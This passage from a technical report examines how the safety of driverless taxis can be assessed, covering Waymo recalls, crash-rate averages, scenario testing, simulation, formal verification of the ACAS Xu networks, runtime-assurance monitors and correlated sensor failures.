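Recall 26E087 concerns junctions where police officers or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* gives the fullest account of the crash that led to it, on 8 May 2026. A taxi stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. The junction looked clear, so the taxi moved forward and hit a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction.

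A human driver would normally remember the signal and wait. The taxi seems to have acted only on what its sensors could detect at that moment, much as Uber's software in Tempe discarded the woman's earlier positions. Waymo sent out an update between mid-September and 6 November, before filing the recall. Two weeks is too short to judge the remedy.

### A good average with repeated failures

Waymo can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers while its taxis keep making the same mistakes in a few situations. An overall crash rate is an average in which each situation counts in proportion to how often it occurs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a taxi has 80% fewer crashes than a human driver in 99.9% of its miles, but 20 times as many in the remaining 0.1%. If human drivers crash equally often in both kinds of mile, the taxi's rate relative to theirs is

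0.999 × 0.2 + 0.001 × 20 ≈ 0.22

The taxi still has 78% fewer crashes overall, so someone looking only at the total would not suspect that one mile in a thousand was 20 times as dangerous.

Most of the events behind Waymo's recalls did not raise its average crash rate, because a taxi that drives past a school bus without hitting anyone adds a mile to the record but no crash. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers also leaves out freeways, so its published comparison provides little evidence about how its taxis handle closed freeway lanes.

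Rare situations come up often in a large fleet. A fleet that drives two million miles a week will encounter a once-in-a-million-miles event about twice a week. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo vehicles in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company added cars. However, the newspaper's own analysis of federal data found that the crash rate per million miles was falling.

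Whether to give more weight to average safety or to a particular failure depends on the question. A city considering whether robotaxis will reduce injuries should mainly look at the average. But safe driving elsewhere does little to protect a road worker behind a row of cones, and a regulator can remove that risk without taking the taxis off other streets. California did roughly this by closing the freeways to Waymo and leaving its other services running. Waymo's good average did not justify continued freeway driving, but it should not be dismissed because of the freeway incidents.

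### Carrying evidence into a new context

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, argue that assessors tend to either count every mile from the old setting or discard the whole record. The researchers extend conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) so that part of the record can carry over.

In their example, a car has driven through autumn and winter in a city, and an assessor wants to make a claim about spring and summer in the same city. The roads and the software stay the same, but rain, darkness and traffic occur in different proportions. She counts driving in scenarios, short episodes such as approaching a crossing in the rain, and wants to show that the car fails in fewer than one summer scenario in 1,000. Before looking at the driving record, she states two beliefs:

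- She is 80% confident, for each season separately, that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000.
- She is 90% confident that the car is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter. Adverse scenarios make up 9% of summer driving, against 14% in winter, which supports this belief.

The method then searches every combination of winter and summer failure rates consistent with these beliefs and reports the lowest confidence. Suppose the car completes 200 summer scenarios without a failure. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate a confidence of 84.4% without winter evidence and 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. They estimate that the 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones.

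Winter driving is a poor substitute for summer driving because it can address only part of the assessor's doubt. Some of her initial 20% doubt about the car's summer performance is that the car may be bad in both seasons, and a clean winter record makes that less likely. But she is only 90% sure that the car is no worse in summer than in winter, so a sceptic can assign the other 10% to the possibility that it is safe in winter and dangerous in summer. Such a car would also have a perfect winter record, so no amount of winter driving can remove this doubt. With 200 summer scenarios, it keeps the confidence below about 90.5%, and only more summer driving can raise that limit.

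The same reasoning shows when old evidence doesn't help. If the assessor were only 80% sure that summer is no worse, the sceptic could assign all of the assessor's 20% doubt to the possibility that the car is safe in winter but dangerous in summer. The winter record would then add nothing to her worst-case confidence. The record can help only if her belief that summer is no worse is stronger than her belief that the car already meets its goal in summer.

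The published numbers seem slightly optimistic. Without winter evidence, the calculation should reduce to the earlier CBI formula for a single setting, which gives 82.7% rather than 84.4%. The paper omits the proof of its theorem, so the figure of 120 is best treated as a rough guide. The example's target of one failure in 1,000 scenarios is also far looser than driving on public roads would require, and the example assumes that the car has not failed in either season.

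More importantly, the example changes the environment but keeps the software fixed, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software changes to future work. An assessor can compare two seasons using weather and traffic records, but she has no similar records for the differences between two versions of a neural network. Waymo presumably expected its August 2025 release to be no worse than the previous version. That may have been true of the taxis' driving on average, but the release was worse around school buses.

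## What can testing, simulation and mathematical proof show before a system enters service?

A new software release has no road record of its own. Before using it to carry passengers, developers can test it in situations they choose, run it in a simulator, or prove mathematically that part of it behaves as intended. These methods produce evidence much faster than driving does, but they rely on assumptions that only real operation can fully check.

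### Scenario-based testing

A driverless taxi spends most of its time in situations that hardly test it. In scenario-based testing, engineers choose the situations and reproduce them in a simulator, on a closed track or on public roads. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, describe four levels of detail:

- A functional scenario is a description in ordinary language, such as "a person steps out from behind a parked van".
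- An abstract scenario puts that description into a form a computer can read.
- A logical scenario adds ranges, such as a taxi speed of 20 to 50 km/h and a distance to the person of 5 to 40 metres.
- A concrete scenario gives every quantity a single value, so testers can run it.

Engineers take scenarios from recorded driving, crash reports and hazard analyses, then vary the quantities in each one. Six quantities with ten possible values each give a million scenarios, so testers can run only a sample. Developers often decide when to stop by measuring coverage, the share of possible scenarios or combinations they have tested. Zhao and colleagues object that dividing a continuous quantity into steps is arbitrary, and that even 100% coverage gives no estimate of the remaining risk.

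A pass rate doesn't give one either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers run 1,000 concrete scenarios of each of three kinds.

| Encounter | Failures in 1,000 tests | Share of encounters, city A | Share of encounters, city B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person at a marked crossing by day | 1 | 90% | 60% |
| Person crossing elsewhere at night | 20 | 9.9% | 39% |
| Wheelchair user crossing at night in rain | 300 | 0.1% | 1% |

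The taxi passes 89% of the tests. To get a failure rate, engineers have to multiply each kind's failure rate by how often that kind occurs, then add the results:

failure rate = Σ (share of encounters × failure rate in that kind of encounter)

This gives a failure rate of 0.32% in city A and 1.14% in city B. The same software with the same test results would fail more than three times as often in city B, and the 11% failure rate in testing is far higher than either. The values within each kind of scenario need weights too. If testers mostly choose short distances because these are harder for the taxi, they will overestimate its failure rate unless they correct for that choice.

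The sum leaves out unlisted scenarios. If one encounter in 1,000 in city A is unlisted and the taxi fails in half of those, the true rate is 0.37% rather than 0.32%. The difference is small here, but it would make a target of one failure in a million unreachable.

ISO 21448 includes the formula for failure-free driving distance in road tests, but *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) points out that the result is justified only if the test routes sufficiently cover the relevant hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown.

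Zhao and colleagues show that whether scenario-based testing finds a fault more reliably than ordinary driving depends on how often the affected scenario occurs on the road. Suppose a fault affects a tenth of the concrete scenarios within one logical scenario, and testers divide 1,000 tests equally among 100 logical scenarios. Ten tests cover the affected logical scenario, which gives a 65% chance of finding the fault. If that logical scenario makes up only 0.01% of normal driving, 1,000 scenarios drawn at random from the road would have about a 1% chance of revealing the fault. If it makes up 10%, random driving would almost certainly reveal the fault, while scenario-based testing would still have a 65% chance because 990 of its tests cover other logical scenarios.

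### Making rare failures common

Even a fast simulator takes a long time to produce failures that occur once in a million encounters. In importance sampling, testers make dangerous conditions more common in the simulation than in real life, then give each failure less weight to compensate.

Suppose a person steps out in front of the taxi in one encounter in 1,000, and the road is slippery in one encounter in 100. The two conditions are independent, and the taxi hits the person in a fifth of the encounters that combine them. The true collision rate is

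0.001 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.000002

or two in a million. At natural frequencies, testers would need about 250 million runs to see 500 collisions.

Instead, they make each condition occur in half of all runs. Both conditions then occur in a quarter of the runs, and about 500 of 10,000 runs end in a collision. The weight of each collision is the natural probability of its conditions divided by their probability in the simulation:

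weight = (0.001 ÷ 0.5) × (0.01 ÷ 0.5) = 0.00004

estimated rate = 500 × 0.00004 ÷ 10,000 = 0.000002

The testers recover the true rate with a random error of about 4%, using 25,000 times fewer runs.

The result depends on the testers choosing the right conditions. Suppose low sun also blinds the taxi's camera and causes a crash in one in 100,000 ordinary encounters, where the road is dry and nobody steps out. Only about 2,500 of the 10,000 runs are now ordinary encounters, so the testers have roughly a 2.5% chance of seeing such a crash. They would probably still report two collisions in a million, although the true rate would be about 12 in a million. The testers also need to know how often the conditions occur naturally. If roads are slippery three times as often as the testers think, their estimate for the first kind of collision is a third of the true rate. As Salako and Muhammad note,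 methods of this kind typically depend on detailed data or validated models.

Adaptive stress testing can help when testers don't know which conditions to choose. A learning program controls the taxi's surroundings, such as the pedestrian's movements and the noise in the sensors, and tries to cause a collision. It earns a large bonus for a collision and loses points for improbable events. If a run ends safely, it also loses points according to how far the taxi was from a collision. Over many runs, it tends to find plausible ways for a crash to happen, rather than unlikely ones such as a pedestrian sprinting into the taxi's path. Researchers developed the method to test ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft.

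The program is designed to find likely failures, but adding up their probabilities does not give the total failure rate, because it may have missed many others. Developers can still use the failures it finds to choose conditions for importance sampling. If it finds no collision, the taxi may be safe or the search may have been poor.

### From near misses to collisions

Near misses are much more common than collisions, so engineers would like to estimate the collision rate from them. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a set of data. It shows that, under fairly general conditions, values beyond a high enough threshold approximately follow one family of curves. For near misses, the share that are worse than the threshold by more than y is

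(1 + ξy ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ).

For example, engineers might measure the time between a pedestrian leaving the taxi's path and the taxi reaching the same point. They count a gap below one second as a near miss, and a gap of zero is a collision, so y = 1. Suppose they record 200 near misses in a million encounters, with no collisions, and estimate σ at 0.2 seconds. The predicted number of collisions then depends heavily on the shape:

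| ξ | Share of near misses that would be collisions | Collisions per million encounters |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 3.5 |

With 200 near misses, random error alone could move the estimate of ξ by about 0.14 in either direction. The table keeps σ fixed for simplicity, but engineers would estimate σ and ξ from the same data. Even with σ fixed, the data could fit a collision rate close to zero or one of several per million.

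More data would narrow the range but would not test the main assumption, which is that collisions are extreme versions of the recorded near misses. This is plausible for a driver who brakes a little late on most days and much too late once in a decade, but less plausible for a taxi whose detector occasionally misses a person completely. Such a taxi may keep a comfortable gap in every recorded encounter and then hit somebody without braking. Its near misses would show how much room its planner normally leaves, but little about its detector.

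The method also assumes stable conditions, so engineers can't simply combine near misses from before and after a software update.

### Checking the simulator

A simulator has to reproduce the taxi's physics, what its sensors would detect, and how other people would behave. Volvo's reconstruction of the Tempe crash, for example, assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. *TIGARS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020), a project on the assurance of autonomous road vehicles, recommends that developers establish confidence in both the behaviour they model and the software that runs the simulation. Developers sometimes have to change the taxi's software to make it work in the simulator, and they then need to justify treating the results as evidence about the unchanged version.

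One check is to run comparable scenarios on the road and in the simulator and compare the failure rates. Zhao and colleagues propose accepting a simulator if the two estimated rates differ by less than a chosen margin with a chosen level of confidence. They illustrate this with invented numbers for near misses, a margin of two percentage points and 95% confidence:

| Stage | Near misses | Rate | Confidence that the gap is within the margin |
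|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 17 in 500 | 3.4% | – |
| First simulator | 45 in 2,000 | 2.25% | 83% |
| First simulator, more runs | 102 in 4,000 | 2.55% | 91% |
| Improved simulator | 58 in 2,000 | 2.9% | Just over 95% |

The improved simulator passes, and the developer runs 50,000 scenarios in it. These give a near-miss rate between 2.69% and 2.98%, with 95% confidence.

That narrow range applies only to the simulator. The 500 road scenarios are consistent with a rate between about 1.8% and 5.0%, and more simulated runs cannot narrow the range for the road without further evidence that the simulator matches it. The accepted margin of two percentage points is also more than half the measured road rate.

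The check is weakest for the most serious failures. If the developer counted crashes instead of near misses, 500 road scenarios would probably contain none, so a simulator in which the taxi could never crash would match the road data perfectly. Zhao and colleagues recognise this problem and say that developers also need evidence about the quality of the simulator's physical models and how the simulator was built. They add that the simulator and the road can have similar overall failure rates but different failures. A simulator that leaves out a real hazard may get somebody killed, which is worse than wasting an engineer's time on a crash that could never happen on the road.

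Some developers now use learned world models as simulators. These are neural networks, trained on recorded driving, that generate a car's next camera images based on what the car does. Wayve, a British self-driving company, built one called GAIA-1. Such models can produce more realistic scenes than hand-built graphics and generate variations of a recorded street.

A world model can generate a realistic image that is still wrong in ways that affect safety. If it places a pedestrian a metre too far from the kerb, the taxi may brake in the simulation but not on the road. Small errors can also build up, because the model generates each image partly from the previous ones. Recorded driving contains few crashes, so the model has few examples of the situations testers most want to study. The model is itself learned from data, and developers need to check its physics and the behaviour of its simulated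 road users against real driving, as they would with any other simulator.

### Proof and the ACAS Xu networks

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated range. The best-known example for neural networks involves ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice for a very large number of encounters and stored the results in a table of more than two gigabytes. Researchers then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table's advice in a few megabytes, which suits the limited memory of flight computers.

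Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach similar heights. It has five inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft
- the direction to it
- its heading relative to one's own
- one's own speed
- the other aircraft's speed

The network scores five possible pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the one with the lowest score. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes each network as having 300 neurons in six layers.

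One property is that the network must not advise an aircraft that it is "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and flying towards it. Testers could try a million such encounters and still miss one where the network gives the wrong advice. A verification program, or solver, has to account for every encounter the property covers.

It can do this because each neuron in the networks simply adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero if it is not. For any given pattern of active and inactive neurons, the whole network reduces to linear arithmetic, which a solver can handle exactly. But 300 neurons have 2^300 possible patterns, or about 10^90, so the solver has to rule out large groups of them at once.

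For example, a very small network might take an input x between −1 and 1. Neuron A outputs x if x is positive and zero otherwise. Neuron B outputs −x if x is negative and zero otherwise. The network outputs A + B, and the property to verify is that this sum never exceeds 1.5.

1. The solver finds limits for each neuron separately. A is at most 1 and B is at most 1, so the output is at most 2. This is not enough to prove the property.
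2. It splits the range in two. If x is zero or more, B is inactive and the output is at most 1.
3. If x is zero or less, A is inactive and the output is again at most 1.

The two cases cover every input, so the property holds. If the property had been that the output never exceeds 0.9, the solver could have returned x = 1 as a counterexample, and anyone could have checked it by running the network. Most leading verifiers combine limits and splitting in the same way, but much faster.

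In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the ACAS Xu networks and checked them with a solver called Reluplex. It proved several and found counterexamples to others. One violated property applied when the aircraft were far apart vertically and the previous advice was "weak left". The network was supposed to repeat that advice or advise "clear of conflict", but the solver found an encounter in which it did neither. Kaulen and colleagues report that the original checks took from seconds to days, and that some never finished.

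### What verifiers can handle now

By 2025, three of the competing tools could settle all 186 combinations of ACAS Xu network and property, with a limit of about two minutes per combination. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 3,618 verification problems. α,β-CROWN won, as it had the year before. The runner-up, vibecheck, was a new tool that its developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. The table shows the sizes of some networks in the 2026 competition and how many problems α,β-CROWN settled in 2025, by proof or by counterexample.

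| Network | Property | Parameters | Inputs | Settled in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Right kind of advice in a range of encounters | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | Same label after a tiny change in colour values | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | Same label after a small change to the image | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
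| VGGNet16 | Same label after changes to one or more pixels | 138 million | About 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

How hard a problem is depends on more than the size of the network. VGGNet16 is by far the largest of these networks, but some of the properties to be verified for it involve changes to a single pixel. The proposers of the vision transformer problems had removed the easy ones.

The competition also includes an object detector, the closest match to the taxi's pedestrian detector. The property to be checked is that the network still finds the same object in at least one place after any small change to an image. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled 61 of 72 such problems. But the detector is a much-reduced version of an older design, and its images measure only 52 by 52 pixels, while a high-definition camera image has over 700 times as many pixels.

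Verifiers can also give wrong answers. In 2025, the organisers included 50 problems in which every property was false. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported proofs for 12 of these problems, and another tool, CORA, reported proofs for 18. According to Kaulen and colleagues, such answers probably indicate bugs in the verifier.

Another tool, NNV, has a mode for larger networks that offers only probabilistic guarantees. It reported that 190 of 200 properties of one group of image classifiers held, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29 of the same 200, so the two tools must disagree on at least 19. An assessor who sees the word "verified" needs to know which kind of guarantee it refers to.

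Rounding causes a further difficulty because many verifiers treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. In 2025, the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. For 2026, they fixed the reference software and tightened the rules for accepting counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the numerical details of how a computer runs the network.

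### What each method assumes

| Method | Main assumption | What can remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario-based testing | Engineers know which kinds of scenario occur and how often | Failures in scenarios nobody listed |
| Importance sampling | Testers know the natural frequencies and have chosen the main dangerous conditions | Failures in conditions they made rarer |
| Adaptive stress testing | The search can reach the important failures | The total failure rate |
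| Extreme value theory | Collisions are extreme versions of recorded near misses | Failures that occur without warning |
| Formal verification | The property and the range of inputs match what safety requires | Any danger outside them |

Combining these methods adds less evidence than it might seem to, because developers often run scenario tests, importance sampling and stress tests in the same simulator. An error in the simulator's model of wet roads would affect all three results, so agreement between them would not reveal it. Even far fewer tests on a real wet track would be better evidence.

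### Does proof remove the need for experience?

Proof can replace some testing. It covers every input in a range, which no finite number of tests can do, and developers can repeat it whenever they retrain a network. The competition allowed at most six hours for all 186 ACAS Xu problems, whereas a new release of taxi software might need millions of miles to build a new record. An assessor using conservative Bayesian inference could also base some of her prior confidence on a relevant proof.

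A proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. In the ACAS Xu property about an aircraft straight ahead, the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and the two are closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they will meet or pass in less than a second. Even the strongest turn the network can advise, three degrees per second, would move the aircraft sideways by only about seven metres in that time. The property is a reasonable test for a solver, but proving it shows very little about whether the system prevents collisions. Engineers would have to prove that earlier advice keeps the aircraft apart, which requires a model of how both aircraft move.

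The proof also does not establish that the network's inputs are accurate. If a faulty sensor reports the other aircraft two miles further away than it is, the network can satisfy every property and still give fatal advice. Engineers need data from tests and service to know how often the sensor makes such errors.

The problem is greater for a network that works from camera images. Engineers can't define "pedestrian" with a few numbers, as they can "straight ahead", so they usually prove instead that the network's answer stays the same when the pixels of a particular image change slightly. Such a proof about a photograph of someone in a grey coat normally doesn't extend to a photograph of the same person in a dark blue one, because far too many pixels differ. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that this property fails to support claims about the robustness of the whole system, and that some vision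 networks may be impossible to verify against the properties that matter for safety. They are more hopeful about planning networks.

Researchers have tried to get round this by putting an image generator in front of the network. In one set of competition problems, the generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, then draws a vehicle at that distance. The network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier checks whether the two distances roughly agree. With only five inputs, the problem becomes manageable. In 2025, three tools settled all 21 cases, proving nine and finding counterexamples to 12. But the proofs cover only pictures that the generator can draw, so they don't apply to fog if it never learned to draw fog.

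Dong, Huang and colleagues argue in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) that few networks will ever withstand every small change to every input, and that a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how often a network fails. Their method instead estimates the proportion of wrong answers in small regions around known inputs, then weights each region by how often such inputs occur in service. This gives a probability of misclassification, which an assessor can compare with a target. But the weighting still depends on information about real operation.

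Mathematical proof would not have prevented the Airbus accident at Warsaw either, because the software met its specification and the mistake was in the specification.

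## Can conventional safeguards keep a novel component within safe limits?

The taxi's planner is far too large for the kind of proof that worked on the ACAS Xu networks. Engineers can instead leave it unproven and add a simpler program that takes over before the planner causes harm, an approach called runtime assurance. If this works, much of the safety case can rest on the simpler program, which engineers can check by conventional methods.

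### How runtime assurance works

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the parts of the usual arrangement. In the driverless taxi they would be:

- a primary controller, here the learned planner, which drives nearly all the time and which nobody has fully verified
- a monitor, which measures how close the taxi is to a limit that engineers set in advance
- a switching rule, which determines whose commands reach the brakes and steering
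- a backup controller, which continuously calculates a safe response, such as braking to a stop.

Engineers developed this arrangement, known as the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s, according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). Several times a second, the switching rule checks whether the backup could still stop the taxi in time if the planner kept control until the next check. The planner stays in control if so; otherwise the backup takes over at once. Engineers therefore need to work out only the worst the planner could do before the next check, rather than predict exactly what it will do.

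Braking for a stationary obstacle shows how early the monitor has to act. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW assured its first car that lets the driver look away from the road. They calculate a safe distance from the speed v, the braking deceleration a, the reaction delay T and a margin for control errors:

safe distance = v² ÷ 2a + vT + margin

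Suppose the taxi travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h), brakes at 7 m/s² and takes half a second to react. The monitor checks ten times a second, and between checks the planner might accelerate the taxi at 3 m/s².

| What the distance allows for | Metres |
|---|---|
| Braking to a stop | 16.1 |
| Reaction delay | 7.5 |
| Control errors | 1.0 |
| Travel before the next check | 1.5 |
| Acceleration before the next check | 0.8 |
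| Total | 26.9 |

The backup therefore has to take over when the obstacle is about 27 metres away. If the monitor waited until only the 16 metres of braking distance remained, the taxi would hit the obstacle at about 37 km/h.

Like the two-second braking rule, this threshold fails on a slippery road. If the taxi could brake at only 4 m/s² and started to react at 27 metres, it would still hit the obstacle at about 30 km/h. Engineers could raise the threshold to nearly 40 metres, but the taxi would then brake needlessly on dry days. Otherwise, they need a reliable measurement of how slippery the road is.

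In a related arrangement called doer/checker/fallback, which Salako and Muhammad use as their model, the doer proposes a path and the checker examines it before the car follows it. A selector then approves the path, rejects it or switches to a fallback. Similarly, one channel in BMW's car combines all the sensors to drive comfortably, and the car switches to a safe fallback path if at least two of its three separate sensor channels detect that it has broken a safety limit.

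Aviation has a published practice for runtime assurance, ASTM F3269, which the standards body ASTM International first issued in 2017 for uncrewed aircraft. It covers aircraft with functions too complex to assure in the usual way. Developers pair such a function with a safety monitor and one or more recovery functions, and concentrate conventional assurance on these additions. Choosing a recovery function is harder for an aircraft than for a taxi, because an aircraft can't simply stop.

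### How much a checker helps

Suppose the planner does something dangerous once in 10,000 hours, and the checker misses one in 1,000 of those failures. If the two fail independently, the rates multiply:

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

The taxi would have one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, which is a thousand times better than the planner alone.

Now suppose that 1% of the planner's failures also defeat the checker, for example because heavy spray blinds the sensors that both rely on. The checker still catches all but one in 1,000 of the rest:

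1/10,000 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 1/910,000

This is about eleven times worse. Improving the checker hardly helps, because even if it missed only one in 10,000 of the other failures, the taxi would still have a dangerous failure about once in 990,000 hours. The developer would do better to look for causes that make the component and the checker fail together.

Testing the planner and the checker separately takes no less time than testing the whole taxi if testers wait for the planner to fail by itself. By the rule of three, showing directly that the taxi fails no more than once in 10 million hours takes 30 million hours without a failure. Showing that the planner fails no more than once in 10,000 hours takes only 30,000. But to show that the checker misses no more than one planner failure in 1,000, testers need to see it catch 3,000 in a row. Waiting for that many failures takes 3,000 ×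 10,000 hours, or 30 million hours.

This approach therefore saves effort only if testers can provoke failures, for example by feeding the checker dangerous plans in a simulator. They then have to argue that the checker would catch real failures as easily as the ones they invented.

A checker also has to avoid false alarms. At ten checks a second, it runs 36,000 checks an hour, so one false alarm per million checks would make a taxi brake unnecessarily about every 28 hours, and a fleet of 1,000 taxis would do so 36 times an hour. These false alarms put developers under pressure to make the checker less sensitive, as Uber did when it added the one-second delay before emergency braking.

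### Why failures coincide

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment on whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million test cases.

Most of the programs were very reliable, and 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently. The students had worked separately but often made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

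Most of the failures in the experiment affected only one program, so a second program can still help. But the experiment shows that an engineer can't multiply two failure rates to estimate how often both programs will fail just because different people wrote them. Similarly, two pedestrian detectors trained by different teams may both miss wheelchair users at dusk if both sets of training images contain few examples of them.

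A backup identical to the main component offers less protection than one with a different design, because the same software fault can disable both, as happened with Ariane 5's backup computer. *GURU* (2026), a paper on the use of AI agents in engineering and operations, cites a review of digital control systems in nuclear plants, which found that software faults present in every identical copy were the dominant cause of simultaneous failures. The established defence is to use different designs.

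Sensor diversity usually means combining cameras, radar and lidar. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging a sensor set by the conditions it can cope with rather than by the number of sensors. Low sun may cause three cameras to fail at once, but it probably won't cause both a camera and a radar to fail. However, the radar may not be able to tell whether the object ahead is a person.

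### BMW's factor of 100

BMW's Personal Pilot L3 drives the car in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Werling and colleagues explain its design through simplified examples with illustrative numbers. In one example, the car has a camera, a radar and a lidar, and it brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. An error in a single sensor therefore can't make the car brake needlessly or keep it from braking when it should.

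Testers record 1,000 representative encounters with pedestrians, in which the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 people. Zero misses in 1,000 doesn't prove that a sensor never misses, so the engineers add one to the number of misses and two to the number of encounters. This gives miss rates of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The car fails to brake if at least two sensors miss, which has a probability of

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

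or about one in 90,000. To reach the same estimate by testing the whole car as a unit, engineers would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure. Werling and colleagues conclude that the design and its assumptions reduce the data needed by a factor of 100.

The most important assumption is that the sensors fail independently. Suppose that in one encounter in 10,000 some condition makes two sensors miss the same person. The true failure rate would then be about ten times the estimate, but there would be about a 90% chance that the 1,000 test encounters included no such case. To show with 95% confidence that joint misses are no more common than the estimate, testers would need about 270,000 encounters without one, which is most of the testing that the voting was meant to avoid.

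Redundant sensors provide less protection when their errors are even weakly correlated. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* describes two statistical models for redundant sensors, one that assumes independent errors and one that allows for dependence. If two sensors each miss two people in 1,000, a correlation of 0.01 between their misses makes joint misses six times as common as they would be if the misses were independent.

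Werling and colleagues say plainly that the factor of 100 comes from a first analysis, and much of their framework deals with dependence. They give examples of it:

- Radar and lidar can both have trouble separating a stationary object from the background.
- Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the distance the car needs to stop.
- A car that loses control of its steering on ice may try to brake to a halt, but the ice affects the brakes too.

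BMW's approach is to study each hazardous scenario separately, train the sensor channels on independent data, and vary the conditions on a test track to find which ones affect several sensors. The engineers then build these links into a simulation. This is much better than multiplying three miss rates, but the simulation can't include a shared cause that nobody has listed. Werling and colleagues also acknowledge that the strength of a dependence is hard to estimate from a handful of failures.

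The examples also treat some shared parts as reliable, including the program that counts the votes and the measurement of the car's own speed. The real system works only in slow motorway traffic, where the range of shared causes is much narrower than on a city street.

In another example, the redundant design wasn't enough. With a stopped vehicle partly blocking the lane, the simulated risk was about ten times the limit for all scenarios combined. Speed had the largest effect on risk in the simulation, so the engineers added a simple limit on how much faster the car may go than traffic in the next lane, which doesn't depend on recognising the obstacle.

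### Monitors for unfamiliar conditions

A braking rule can't detect that a camera image is unlike anything in the training data, so some developers add an input monitor for this kind of distribution shift. The monitor typically compares the network's internal response to a new image with its responses to the training images, and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends setting the threshold by testing the system around known failures and safety limits, but warns that the resulting threshold carries no formal guarantee. A threshold set this way does not account for failures that nobody knew about.

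The choice is harder when unfamiliar inputs are rare, because most alarms can then be false. Researchers often compare input monitors by their false-alarm rate at the setting that catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this rate is 5% and that one encounter in 10,000 is unfamiliar. In a million encounters, the monitor would catch 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raise about 50,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 500 would be real, so the taxi could not make an emergency stop at each one, though it could perhaps slow down a little.

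A detector may also work well on a strange-looking street and still miss a person on an ordinary one, so unfamiliar images are not necessarily the dangerous ones.

A monitor could also use the detector's confidence scores, but a person the detector misses has no score. A monitor using only these scores would therefore have detected no problem with YOLO11m in the night tests by Mahin and colleagues.

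Developers can also estimate a component's performance from the situation the car is in. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the ODD by conditions such as rain, wind and time of day, and keeps a separate estimate of the component's failure rate for each combination. Developers can collect the data in shadow mode, in which the component runs in the car but doesn't control it. If the software estimates a 70% chance that it is raining, the method counts 70% of each new observation towards the wet estimate and 30% towards the dry one.

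Each estimate comes with a measure of uncertainty, typically 2 ÷ (number of observations + 2) when the outcome is success or failure. The uncertainty is 20% after eight observations and 0.2% after 998. A developer could use this measure to make the taxi slow down in conditions where it has little experience. An overall failure rate would not identify those conditions.

The method requires a way to check whether each detection was right, and a missed person is easy to overlook. It also requires enough data for every combination of conditions. Three yes-or-no conditions give eight situations, but ten give 1,024, and many of those will rarely occur.

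### Monitors that share the planner's perception

The braking rule needs the distance to the nearest obstacle. If that distance comes from the planner's own pedestrian detector, a person the detector misses is also missing from the monitor's calculation. The monitor then correctly calculates from incomplete data that the road is clear, and lets the taxi drive on. It misses nearly all failures of this kind, rather than one in 1,000.

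A better monitor uses a separate and preferably cruder source of information. It may be enough to detect with radar or lidar that something solid is in the lane, since the monitor doesn't have to recognise a person to stop for one. This approach causes more false alarms, because steam or a drifting plastic bag may also look solid.

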